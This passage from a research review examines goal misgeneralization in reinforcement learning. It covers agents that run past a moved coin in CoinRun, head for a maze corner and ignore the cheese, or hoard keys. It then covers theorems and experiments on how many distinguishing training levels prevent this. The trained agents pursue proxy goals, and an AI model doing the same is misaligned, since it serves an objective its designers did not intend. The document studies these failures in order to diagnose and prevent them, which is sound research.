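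A stricter version of the idea doesn't solve this on its own. *Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) turns a similar principle into a training method. The agent trains in several domains and must learn a representation of its input from which a single policy is optimal in all of them. This is meant to make the policy depend on the causes of success instead of on accidents of one domain. Sonar and colleagues report better generalization in grid worlds and in a task where a robot opens doors with varying physical properties. But if the coin is on the right in every training domain, turning right is also optimal in all of them, so the method needs at least some domains where the coin is not on the right.

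Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that even when the agent can see everything it needs, too few training levels may leave it unsure what its observations mean. They imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a new zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right enclosure, or peek through the windows, which works 95% of the time. Reading the map is the optimal policy in every zoo, so the rule that one policy should be best on every level is satisfied, and the robot can learn to read its training maps perfectly. But if limited training would leave it misreading more than 5% of new maps, it would do better to peek, even though reading the map correctly is the best policy on every level.

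The same problem appeared in an experiment with pictures of clothing. The agent had to keep guessing a picture's label until it was right, and it lost a point for each wrong guess. After standard training, an agent that guessed wrong repeated the same guess on every step. Two other agents performed equally well in training but did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other worked through the labels by elimination.

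A coin that is always on the right creates similar uncertainty about the goal, and a cautious agent would allow for the goal being either to reach the coin or to go right. In a maze where it could turn back, the agent could try the right arm first, then go for the coin if nothing happened. Standard training gives it no reason to learn this strategy, because going right always works during training.

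### Cost, comparability and habit

If the principle allows both announced reward changes and moved coins, benchmarks must keep the reward fixed for other reasons. Layouts and graphics are easy to vary, as the survey of 55 environments noted. They are also easier to check. Kirk and colleagues observe that when only the appearance or starting state changes, a designer can usually see intuitively that one policy could be best on every level. When the reward changes, this is often difficult or impossible to verify. The principle therefore discourages even reward changes that satisfy it, because a designer may not be able to show that they do.

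The survey's other practical reasons were that robots trained in simulation usually keep the same task in reality, as with Peng and colleagues' puck, and that a shared reward keeps scores comparable. Suppose instead that training levels give a reward of 1 for a coin and test levels give 10 for a gem. An agent that succeeds on 90% of the training levels and 50% of the test levels has average returns of 0.9 and 5, and a generalization gap of −4.1, as if it did better on the test levels. Designers can largely fix this by rescaling each task's scores, for instance so that 0 is a random agent's score and 1 is an average person's. Comparability is therefore a weaker reason than cost for keeping the reward fixed.

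Habit probably matters as well, because research on transfer, which reuses what an agent learned on earlier tasks, developed the opposite habit. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues note in *Robust Successor Features* (2026) that this field has traditionally studied tasks that differ only in their reward function. Research on robustness has concentrated on uncertain physics. The paper's method handles both kinds of change under restrictive mathematical assumptions, and is tested on a grid-based benchmark. Changing only the reward is therefore a familiar experiment, even though none of the environments in the survey was built around it.

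### Avalon: twenty tasks and one reward

Some designers keep the reward fixed on purpose, as Albrecht and colleagues did in Avalon, a 3D survival game in which the agent has to find food and avoid dangers such as predators and falls. Avalon has 20 tasks, including climbing, hunting, opening doors and building bridges. In all of them, the reward at each step is the change in the agent's energy, which increases only when it eats. Each task has its own world generator that makes the relevant skill necessary, for example by placing food where the agent must climb to reach it.

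Their main reason was transfer between tasks. In collections of unrelated games such as Atari, learning one game may not help with another and can even hurt. They expected shared rewards and physics to make generalization more feasible. They also wanted to avoid hand-made rewards for each task, which often rely on information that the agent can't observe. A shared reward makes tasks easier to combine, too. A reward function with a separate term for each step soon becomes unwieldy, but a generator can put a chasm inside a ring of cliffs and food in the middle without changing the reward.

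Albrecht and colleagues also recorded 32 volunteers playing for about 215 hours and scaled the scores so that the human average was 1 and a random agent's was 0. In their main test, agents trained on 16 basic tasks and were then tested on those tasks plus four that combined several skills. The best result in 2022 was 0.274 on the basic tasks and 0.042 on the combined ones. Agents trained on a single task couldn't learn to climb, descend or avoid predators, but agents trained on many tasks partly could, which is some evidence of transfer. This comparison changed the number of training tasks but kept the reward the same, so it supports sharing structure between tasks in general but doesn't show how much the shared reward contributed.

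Avalon's single reward doesn't prevent agents from learning proxy goals. To help agents with low-resolution vision, its designers guarantee that food is always near a building or one of certain large trees, which are visible from far away. An agent could learn to seek out large trees for their own sake and do nearly as well as one that seeks food. A level could distinguish these agents by putting food in the open and none near the large trees. Such a level should be feasible because Avalon gives researchers fine control over its worlds, and it would satisfy the principle because finding and eating the food would still be the best policy. But if agents scored as low as they did in 2022, most of their failures on this level would probably be capability failures.

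Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *Kinetix*, made the same choice on a much larger scale. A program generates tens of millions of two-dimensional physics puzzles, and in every one the agent must make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. They chose this simple, fixed reward to help train a general agent. They justify the test by arguing that one policy could in theory be optimal on every level, because all levels share the same structure and the agent can observe everything. This argument closely resembles the principle of unchanged optimality. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) keeps the same rule for reinforcement learning, and *DeepPHY* (2025) keeps it for testing vision-language models. Matthews and colleagues say Kinetix could work with many other rewards but leave that to future work.

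### The case for new goals

Kirk and colleagues accept the principle but disagree that benchmarks should therefore avoid changing rewards. They argue that without progress on new goals, reinforcement learning will remain limited to less ambitious problems or less general uses. Besides describing the goal to the agent, as instruction-following benchmarks do, they suggest relaxing the zero-shot requirement so that agents can keep learning after deployment and needn't have the right policy from the start. The benchmark *SpecRLBench* (2026) tests how well agents generalize across formal task specifications. Its designers acknowledge that its set of specifications is still limited and its worlds are fairly abstract, with coloured zones standing in for goals.

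Avalon partly meets the demand for new goals, because many apparently new tasks don't need a new reward. An agent seeking food may have to climb a cliff one day and open a door the next. But a reward based on the agent's own energy can't express every request. If someone asks the agent to bring back a piece of fruit without eating it, the reward has to change, and the agent needs some way to learn of the change.

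## CoinRun and Maze, before and after the goal was moved

Cobbe and colleagues released CoinRun with the coin in the same place in every level, though it could move between levels without breaking the rule that one policy should be best on all of them. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, altered two other games from the same suite in similar ways, and found that skilled agents pursued the wrong goals.

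### The games as released

CoinRun became the first of Procgen's 16 games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* describes how the games' generator chooses each level's layout, its graphics, and the positions and timing of enemies. The agent sees only a 64×64-pixel colour image of the screen. In the standard test, it trains on 500 levels, or 200 at the easy setting, and then plays levels from the full distribution with no further training. Agents overfitted to small training sets in almost every game, and closing the generalization gap took as many as 10,000 levels.

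Adding more levels can't remove a regularity that the generator builds into all of them. In CoinRun the coin is always at the far right, and in Ninja, another platform game, the rewarded mushroom is always at the end of the level. Maze's generator puts the cheese at a random spot, so an agent that always went to one corner would do badly even in training. Plunder goes further and displays the goal on screen, with a picture in the bottom left corner showing the colour of the enemy ships the agent has to sink. An ordinary score is therefore much better evidence about an agent's goal in some of these games than in others, but the suite's overall score averages all 16.

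Scattering the coins was technically easy. Cobbe and colleagues had already built a variant, CoinRun-Platforms, which has several coins in random places and sometimes requires the agent to retrace its steps. They used it as a further test of overfitting, and the version with the fixed coin remained the standard one.

Procgen's designers did allow for rewards that an agent can get without much skill. For each game, they trained a policy whose view of the screen they had blanked out, and used its score as the zero point when rescaling returns:

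normalized return = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min).

Collecting the coin in CoinRun earns a reward of 10. The blind policy averaged 5, so it collected the coin on about half the levels without seeing anything. Experiments that move the coin need a similar baseline.

### The coin moves

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place. Procgen agents needed only a tenth as many levels to close the generalization gap, so memorized levels are unlikely to explain the result. In the test, the coin was at a random place that the agent could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level. They did this consistently across training runs with different random seeds. In their slides, Langosco and colleagues distinguish this behavior from a capability failure in the same game,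 which they caused by changing the contrast of the picture.

*Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an earlier account of the project, also tested a CoinRun agent that another team had trained and published for an interpretability study. When the coin was moved, that agent also ran past it. Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote that study, agreed in a comment that the end of the level was the better description of what the agent was trying to reach.

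Shah and colleagues replicated the result with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, so the failure is not specific to one algorithm or one team's code. They trained ten agents from different random seeds and ran each for 1,000 episodes.

Slightly varying the coin's position in training largely fixed this failure. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often in the test. Shah and colleagues got a similar improvement by placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level. Their agents also found coins in the rest of the level, where they had never seen one. Later researchers, including Abdel Sadek and colleagues, have studied how many training levels need to separate the goal from its usual location.

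Randomizing the coin's position may also have caused more capability failures. Commenting on jbkjr and Langosco's account, adamShimi pointed out that their chart showed goal failures falling to about a third with 2% random coins, while capability failures became more frequent. adamShimi guessed that a few random coins teach an agent that running right is not enough before it has the skill to do anything better. Nobody seems to have tested this guess, but a single average score would have combined the two changes.

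### Coins collected by accident

A CoinRun level is a long strip, so an agent that runs to the end hits the coin by accident in many levels. Its score on a test where the coin has been moved can therefore look like partial success.

The cleanest comparison is with the same agent when the coin is invisible. Touching the coin still gives the reward, so any reward the agent earns comes from accidental contact. Shah and colleagues found that their original agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. In Langosco and colleagues' tests, however, agents missed the coin less often when it was visible than when it was invisible, even if it had never been moved during training. The two results don't quite agree, but both would be compatible with some agents having a weak attraction to the coin, too small to affect behaviour on most levels.

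Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used a cruder baseline in *CoinRun*. Their scripted policy, which chooses at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right, collected 55.50% of the coins. An agent trained in the usual way collected 59.13% on 50,000 test levels. With that many levels, the difference of 3.63 percentage points is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show that the agent had learned to seek the coin. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent reached more coins because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. An invisible-coin test would have shown whether the coin itself mattered, because it compares an agent with itself and so holds skill constant. They looked at the agent's behaviour instead. In one episode it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it.

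They then tried to correct the goal with a proprietary method called ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"). The agent first trained on ordinary levels. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly moving right, and saved the pictures from the first 50 steps of each without any reward information. ACE compared these pictures with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person looked at a typical high-scoring picture for each candidate and chose the one for getting the coin. The agent then practised for 100,000 steps on moved-coin levels, using the chosen function as its reward. A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and maximized the average of the two candidates.

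| Agent | Coins collected | Rescaled: scripted policy = 0, every coin = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted policy that moves right | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% | 0.08 |
| ACE, prudent version | 65.42% | 0.22 |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% | 0.36 |

The last column applies Procgen's formula for normalized return, with the scripted policy as the zero point. On this scale, the standard agent's 59% looks much less impressive, and ACE's gain is clearly real. In a level where the standard agent had been stuck against the wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin. But the ACE agent practised on the kind of level used in the test, so the comparison isn't zero-shot, and some of the improvement may come from that practice. ACE still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and the percentages don't show whether it died on the way to them, got stuck or ran past them.

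One of their examples shows that goals and capabilities can be hard to separate. The standard agent stayed on the left of a level, apparently because monsters blocked its way to the right. The ACE agent jumped straight to the coin, which ended the episode before the monsters mattered. A scorer would probably count the standard agent's behavior as a capability failure, although the level would have been easy for it if it had had a different goal.

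### Is the goal the wall, or moving right?

If the agent isn't pursuing the coin, it might be heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right. Both produce the same behavior in ordinary levels. Langosco and colleagues distinguished them by examining the two parts of the trained network. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains an actor, which selects actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates only guide the actor's training.

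The researchers collected 950 pictures from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin, and recorded the critic's estimates. These were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic had therefore learned to predict reward from something at the end of the level, probably the wall.

They then made the end wall permeable. An agent trying to reach the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. In the typical episode they plot, the critic's estimate peaks just before the wall, so the actor was leaving the place the critic rated highest. The actor's behavior best fits the goal *move right*, while the critic's estimates fit *be at the wall*.

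Like many summaries, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the learned goal as going to the end of the level. That is accurate enough for ordinary CoinRun, but the permeable wall shows that it isn't quite what the actor learned. After ruling out that an agent learned the true goal, an experimenter still has to determine which of several proxies it learned, and each choice between proxies needs its own test.

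Examining the network on ordinary levels could have misled researchers. The published study of the other team's agent found that the critic seemed to attribute value to the coin. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to moved-coin levels, the coin generally received no positive value. Some network features still responded to coins, but only in combination with other things, such as buzzsaws or coloured ground. Hilton cautioned that the two analyses used slightly different versions of CoinRun, and that the way the tools select features could hide a response to the coin.

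*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested a CoinRun agent that could ask for help whenever it was unsure what to do. An expert trained on moved coins then chose the action. If the agent had registered the misplaced coin as odd, it should have asked for help near the coin, but it rarely did. It asked most often at the far right wall, after it had already run past. Help improved its scores, but asking at random moments worked significantly better than asking when the agent was unsure.

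Trinh and colleagues then trained two controllers on the moved-coin levels to decide when the expert should take over. A controller that received the screen image called the expert on 11.4% of steps when a coin was present and never when there was none. The other received only the output of a late layer of the agent's network, and it called the expert on 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without. It seemed to rely on ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. This conclusion is slightly stronger than the evidence supports, because earlier layers may register a coin that the late layer discards, but it fits the rest of the CoinRun results. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so its position gave the agent no additional information.

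### The cheese goes into the corner

The released version of Maze already varies the cheese's position, so Langosco and colleagues made the opposite change from CoinRun, fixing the cheese in the upper right corner for training and testing on the original game. In the test, the agent went to the upper right corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. This is in some ways better evidence than CoinRun that an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal, because the agent had to find a route to the corner through mazes it had never seen, which it couldn't do by always moving right.

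The researchers next let the cheese appear anywhere in a square region at the upper right, and trained agents on regions from 1 to 16 squares wide. Performance on fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but agents kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese, even in training.

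Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of these agents, which had trained with the cheese in a region of 5 by 5 squares. They ran it in thousands of random mazes and kept 5,239 runs in which the cheese was outside that region and the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some point. Random placement sometimes puts the cheese on the way to the corner, and those runs don't reveal which of the two the agent is after.

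The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs. It went for the cheese in some mazes and for the corner in others, and in a few it reached neither. Mini and colleagues could partly predict which. Using three distances, a simple statistical model was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when it was

- close to the corner in a straight line,
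- few steps from the point where the routes split, and
- close to that point in a straight line.

The apparent influence of straight-line distance from the split is odd, because a wall may block the direct path and only the number of steps affects how soon the mouse reaches the cheese. Mini and colleagues interpret this influence as a sign that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit, though they are more confident that the number of steps influences the choice. The pattern was broadly similar in other agents trained with cheese regions 3 to 15 squares wide. Agents trained with regions 1 or 2 squares wide never pursued cheese outside the 5-by-5 corner.

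Unlike the CoinRun agent, the maze agent clearly represents the goal it sometimes ignores, the cheese. About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 of 128 channels whose activity marks the cheese's position. Replacing that activity with activity recorded in a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the agent's most likely move at the split in 40% of 200 mazes. When the replacement came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. The network has 32,768 numbers at that point, and setting just one of them, in one channel, to a high value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so other parts of the network must also track its position. A broader test of how much such swaps altered the agent's action probabilities across whole mazes gave weaker results than Mini and colleagues had expected.

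Training probably explains the difference between the two games. The Maze agent had to look for the cheese once it reached the region where the cheese could be, whereas the CoinRun agent never had to look for the coin because its position was fixed. A sensible strategy for the mouse in training was to head for the upper right and then go to any cheese nearby, and its behaviour in the test looks much like that strategy applied to the whole maze. There may therefore be no single answer to whether this agent's goal is the cheese or the corner. Reporting success rates at different distances would show this pattern, which an average over all mazes would hide.

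### A yellow gem, a red line and too many keys

Features other than position can also accompany a reward. In another version of Maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, which appeared at random places. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line, so the agent could match the colour or the shape but not both. It chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

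In the 2021 version of the experiment, the agent was trained to reach a yellow gem. When the test offered a yellow star and a red gem, it almost always went to the star. The agent in the other version chose a gem, so the two results together rule out a special attraction to gems, but they don't show that agents always choose by colour.

The last game has an intermediate goal that helps the agent earn the reward. Langosco and colleagues adapted Heist, Procgen's game of locks and keys, into a maze in which the agent collects keys and uses up one key for each chest it opens. Only opening a chest earns a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. With 4 keys and 8 chests, the agent can use every key, and finding keys is the hard part. With 8 keys and 4 chests, half the keys are useless.

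The trained agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which show what it is carrying, and spent the rest of the episode trying. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest it learned this partly because keys appear more often than rewards. The commenter adamShimi proposed that the goal was instead to "collect all the keys and then open all the chests".

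An agent with that second goal would get only a slightly lower ordinary score. At the experiment's discount factor of 0.999, opening a chest 100 steps late reduces its value by about a tenth. Average return was much lower on the test levels than on the training levels, so the agents seem to have missed some rewards as well as collecting others late, unless the test levels offered less reward to begin with. Counting surplus keys would measure the proxy more directly than return does.

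### A formal test for having a goal

All these verdicts depend on someone judging that the agent was acting competently. Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition, based on a method that Orseau and colleagues published in 2018. It asks which of two hypotheses better explains a path τ through the environment. Under the agent hypothesis, the path comes from a policy trying to maximize some reward function R. Under the device hypothesis, it comes from a policy d that reacts to what it observes without pursuing anything. Each hypothesis averages over many possibilities, weighted by a prior η:

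p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

A policy has misgeneralized its goal if it earns low reward in the test and p_agent is greater than p_device on average over its paths. The same calculation indicates which goal the policy probably has, since the probability of a goal R given a path τ is proportional to p(τ | R) η(R).

The test used a 20 by 20 grid in which every accessible square was equally likely in advance to be the goal. The device could see only what kind of square it was facing. In the results below, a lower number in the middle columns means a better explanation.

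| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, shortest route to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Goal in its usual place, random steps | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, shortest route to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method gives the intended answers. A direct walk to the old spot is about 8 million times (e^15.9) more probable under the agent hypothesis than under the device hypothesis, because the old spot is one of the squares an agent might want to reach. A random walk fits neither hypothesis well. Fifty random choices among four moves have a probability of (1/4)^50, whose negative natural logarithm is 69.3, almost exactly the figure under the device hypothesis. Routes to the old and new spots are equally likely to be classed as an agent's,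 so reward is still needed to distinguish a wrong goal from the right one.

This checks the definition without using a trained agent. The researchers scripted all four kinds of path, including the random one, which turned towards the goal if it crossed a memorized route. They acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. The list of goals also limits what the method can find. A list of squares would have missed the CoinRun actor's apparent goal, "keep moving right", because it is not a square. For CoinRun, the researchers had to guess the proxies and build a test for each, such as the permeable wall.

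### What training had left open

Like the agent in the T-shaped maze, the CoinRun agent never had evidence against "go right", so its choice doesn't show that the learning algorithm made an error. The same ambiguity arises with ACE, which could find both candidate goals but needed a person to choose between them for the agent to pursue only the coin.

That excuse is weaker in some of the other experiments. When the cheese could be anywhere in a 5-by-5 region, most training levels put it somewhere other than the corner square itself, which was evidence against going to that square. In the game of keys and chests, the agent had collected many keys without ever being rewarded for one.

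The yellow gem result is harder to interpret. Training never determined whether the goal was "yellow" or "line", and the designer's intention doesn't obviously settle it either. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only if the agent is meant to collect lines. Someone who wanted yellow things would call the same 89% a success. The experiment measures the agent's preference, which can be scored as right or wrong only if the designer specifies the intended object before looking at the results.

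Shah and colleagues say that they deliberately designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, so the examples provide little evidence of how often it happens outside such experiments. The CoinRun experiment has the same limitation, because its coin never moves in training and always moves in the test. Shah and colleagues propose estimating what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training cause a goal failure when they vary in the test. Procgen would be a reasonable place to start, since several of its games keep the reward at the end of the level.

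### Which outcomes to report

A test with a moved coin should report three rates instead of one average return, all measured on the same levels: how often the agent got the coin, how often it missed the coin but reached the end of the level, and how often it did neither. Langosco and colleagues came close to this, but in the final version of their work they measured capability failures on the training levels and goal failures on the moved-coin levels, so the rates don't describe the same episodes.

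The coin rate also needs the invisible-coin rate beside it. Suppose two agents each collect 60% of moved coins:

| Outcome on moved-coin levels | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Got the coin | 60% | 60% |
| Missed it and reached the end | 37% | 5% |
| Died, got stuck or ran out of time | 3% | 35% |
| Got the coin when it was invisible | 59% | 25% |

With these invented figures, an ordinary benchmark would give both agents the same score. Agent A runs to the right skillfully and picks up whatever is in its path, so more practice on ordinary levels would only make it better at running to the right. Agent B goes for the coin but often dies on the way, so it might only need practice on harder obstacles.

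## How many separating levels training and testing need

Langosco and colleagues largely fixed the CoinRun failure by placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, but the only smaller share they tried was zero. Their result therefore doesn't show how few such levels are needed, or whether 2% would be enough in another game. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied both questions with two theorems and experiments in small mazes.

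### A training share and a deployment share

Their definitions, which use "distinguishing" to mean separating, compare a true goal and a proxy goal on the same levels. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal there for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return under the true goal, where returns run from 0 to 1. In the T-shaped maze with the coin on the left, an agent that goes right earns 0 instead of 1, so the level is C-distinguishing for any C below 1.

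The words "at least one" make the definition broader than it looks. If walls seal off the corner of a maze, no policy can reach it, so all policies are equally good at "go to the corner", including those that avoid the cheese. The level therefore counts as distinguishing, even though a corner-seeking mouse might still run into the cheese. Levels where pursuing the proxy loses some reward, but less than C, fall into neither class.

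Langosco and colleagues count a policy as misgeneralizing its goal only if it earns low reward, but, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, they never formally define "low". Putting a number on the loss fills that gap.

A share α of the training levels are C-distinguishing, as are a larger share β of the levels the agent meets in deployment. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. When α is exactly 0, as in the main CoinRun experiment, it can be impossible to tell the two goals apart from behaviour in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity.

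### Why a high average return is not enough

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes average return over the training levels, but a real training run rarely finds the exact maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues represent this with a tolerance ε: training may end at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Their first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best return there. The proof constructs one:

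1. On every non-distinguishing level, the policy does what is best for the proxy goal. By definition this is also best for the true goal, so it loses nothing.
2. On every C-distinguishing level, it does something that is best for the proxy goal but loses more than C. The definition guarantees that this is possible. It can't lose more than 1, because returns run from 0 to 1.
3. Its average loss in training is therefore at most (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α, which is within the tolerance.
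4. Its average loss in deployment is more than (1 − β) × 0 + β × C = βC.

If 1% of training levels and 90% of deployment levels are separating, and C is 0.8, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in deployment. An optimizer that stops within 0.01 of the maximum may stop at this policy.

The theorem leaves out inductive bias, so it establishes that the bad policy is available but not how likely training is to find it. A share of separating levels just above ε does not necessarily exclude the bad policy. The policy loses more than αC in training, so only a share of at least ε/C (1.25% in this example) is certain to exclude it. Excluding a policy that goes wrong on just half of the separating levels may take twice that share.

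### Minimizing the worst shortfall

The second theorem concerns a different training objective, based on regret. A policy's regret on a level θ is the best return that any policy could get there minus the return it gets itself:

Regret_θ(π) = max over π′ of R_θ(π′) − R_θ(π).

Under the minimax regret objective, an adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent is trained to minimize that regret. A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. The adversary therefore keeps placing the cheese outside the corner until the mouse learns to follow it.

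Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return in deployment, whatever α and β are. Some policy has zero regret on every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0, and a policy within ε of it has worst-case regret of at most ε. Its regret in deployment can't be higher, because the adversary could have chosen exactly the mix of levels found there. With ε = 0.01, the policy loses at most 0.01 in deployment, whereas under the ordinary objective it could lose more than 0.72. If the adversary finds only nearly the worst levels, the guarantee weakens in proportion.

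The comparison slightly favors minimax regret, because the same ε is much harder to achieve for worst-case regret than for average return. With a tolerance of 0.01 on average return, an agent can fail completely on one level in a hundred, but with the same tolerance on worst-case regret, it can lose no more than 0.01 on any level. The theorem doesn't show that training can achieve such low worst-case regret.

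The proof also depends on Irpan and Song's rule that one policy should be best on every level, since otherwise no policy has zero regret everywhere. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows what can go wrong without it. In its example, two T-shaped mazes look identical but have the goal in opposite arms, with a reward of 1 for the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one. The agent can only guess, so its regret stays at 1. In ordinary mazes its regret is at most 0.9, and it could still improve. The adversary ends up choosing only the T-mazes, and the agent may never learn the others. Separating levels with moderate regret could be neglected in the same way. The proposed remedy is to hold the agent's behaviour fixed in the situations that arise on the levels already chosen, then repeat the game on the remaining levels.

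An adversary that looked only for low returns would do worse still, because impossible levels have the lowest returns. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in a maze, the agents performed badly everywhere. Under most training mixes, the cheese was walled off in about 80% of the adversary's levels, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels.

Neither theorem requires anyone to know what the proxy is or which levels are separating. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can train on separating levels once something has identified them, and that the reward is correct there. The first assumption is reasonable for a simulator with adjustable levels. The second is easy to satisfy when the goal is a coin, but less safe for a complicated reward function that its designer checked only on common cases. If the function is wrong on a rare level, a regret-maximizing adversary may train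 the agent intensively on the mistake.

### Thresholds in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid mazes modelled on the Procgen games that Langosco and colleagues altered. The mouse sees the whole 13 by 13 grid. The researchers trained on mixes of ordinary and separating levels in which 0.001% to 10% were separating, and also on only ordinary levels and only separating levels. All test levels came from the generator of separating levels.

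The standard training method, domain randomization, draws levels at random from a fixed mix and maximizes average return. The last column gives the approximate share of separating levels at which this method began to produce agents that pursued the true goal.

| Environment | Ordinary levels | Separating levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
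| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed independently | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | Coin at the far right | Coin anywhere reachable | 2% was enough |

At the published settings, a training run in the first maze draws about 1.6 million levels, so a 10% share is about 160,000 levels. With a 1% share, the mouse would have encountered roughly 16,000 mazes with randomly placed cheese, and it still learned to go to the corner.

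The researchers checked whether low scores on the separating levels were capability failures. The same agents did well on ordinary levels, and on separating levels they reached the corner or the dish. In Keys and Chests, where the proxy is harder to define, the researchers recorded the average number of keys the mouse carried. An average above three suggests a wrong goal, because the test levels have only three chests.

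The threshold also depends on how prominent the proxy is. In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately favoured the wrong goal by giving the mouse the cheese's position once and the dish's position six times. When they gave the dish's position only once, every method was fairly robust even at small shares of separating levels. Extra copies made domain randomization much more likely to fail. Brown and Young found a similar effect that they had not designed. Their agents generally followed an object's shape more than its colour. The cross was the most influential feature and black the least. A designer therefore can't assume that CoinRun's 2% will be enough in another environment.

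The position of the goal in the separating levels may also matter. In the separating levels of one Cheese in the Corner variant, the cheese appeared only within a small square around the corner, while in the test it could appear anywhere. Domain randomization did badly for every size of square. Shah and colleagues got better results with a similar restriction in CoinRun, but they varied the coin's position in every training level.

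The timing of separating levels could matter as well. When Brown and Young trained agents on one object and then another, the agents kept some attraction to features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second object's new feature much less than they would have otherwise. An agent that has already learned to go to the corner might therefore learn less from separating levels that arrive late. *Understanding Goal Generalisation* did not test that directly, and some evidence points the other way. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports that agents in a gridworld moved during training from simple policies with high regret to more complex ones with low regret. "Go to the corner" could be one of the simple policies that an agent eventually abandons.

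Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw some of this in Cheese on a Dish. With a 0.1% share, agents trained with domain randomization gradually stopped going for the dish after 200 million steps, the usual length of training. With smaller shares, they did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million steps, even after 1.5 billion.

### Searching for levels with high regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two regret-based environment design methods, which approximate the minimax regret objective in practice. Prioritized level replay (PLR) alternates between drawing new levels to estimate the agent's regret on them and training the agent on a store of 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the levels it has just used for training. In the main experiments, these edits could move a wall or the mouse's starting point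 but couldn't turn an ordinary level into a separating one, so ACCEL could produce more separating levels only after it had found one.

In Cheese in the Corner, every version of both methods succeeded when 1% of training levels were separating levels, while domain randomization failed. The best version, ACCEL with exact regret values, was robust in all three mazes at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. At that rate, a run in either cheese maze would draw only about 16 separating levels, which ACCEL would then copy and vary.

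When the original mix contained no separating levels, the method had none to copy. But when the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese to a random place, ACCEL still prevented the failure. A designer who suspects that position is a proxy could therefore leave the level generator alone and let the training method move the goal. However, the regret-based methods took about twice as much computing time as domain randomization.

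### When the regret estimate is wrong

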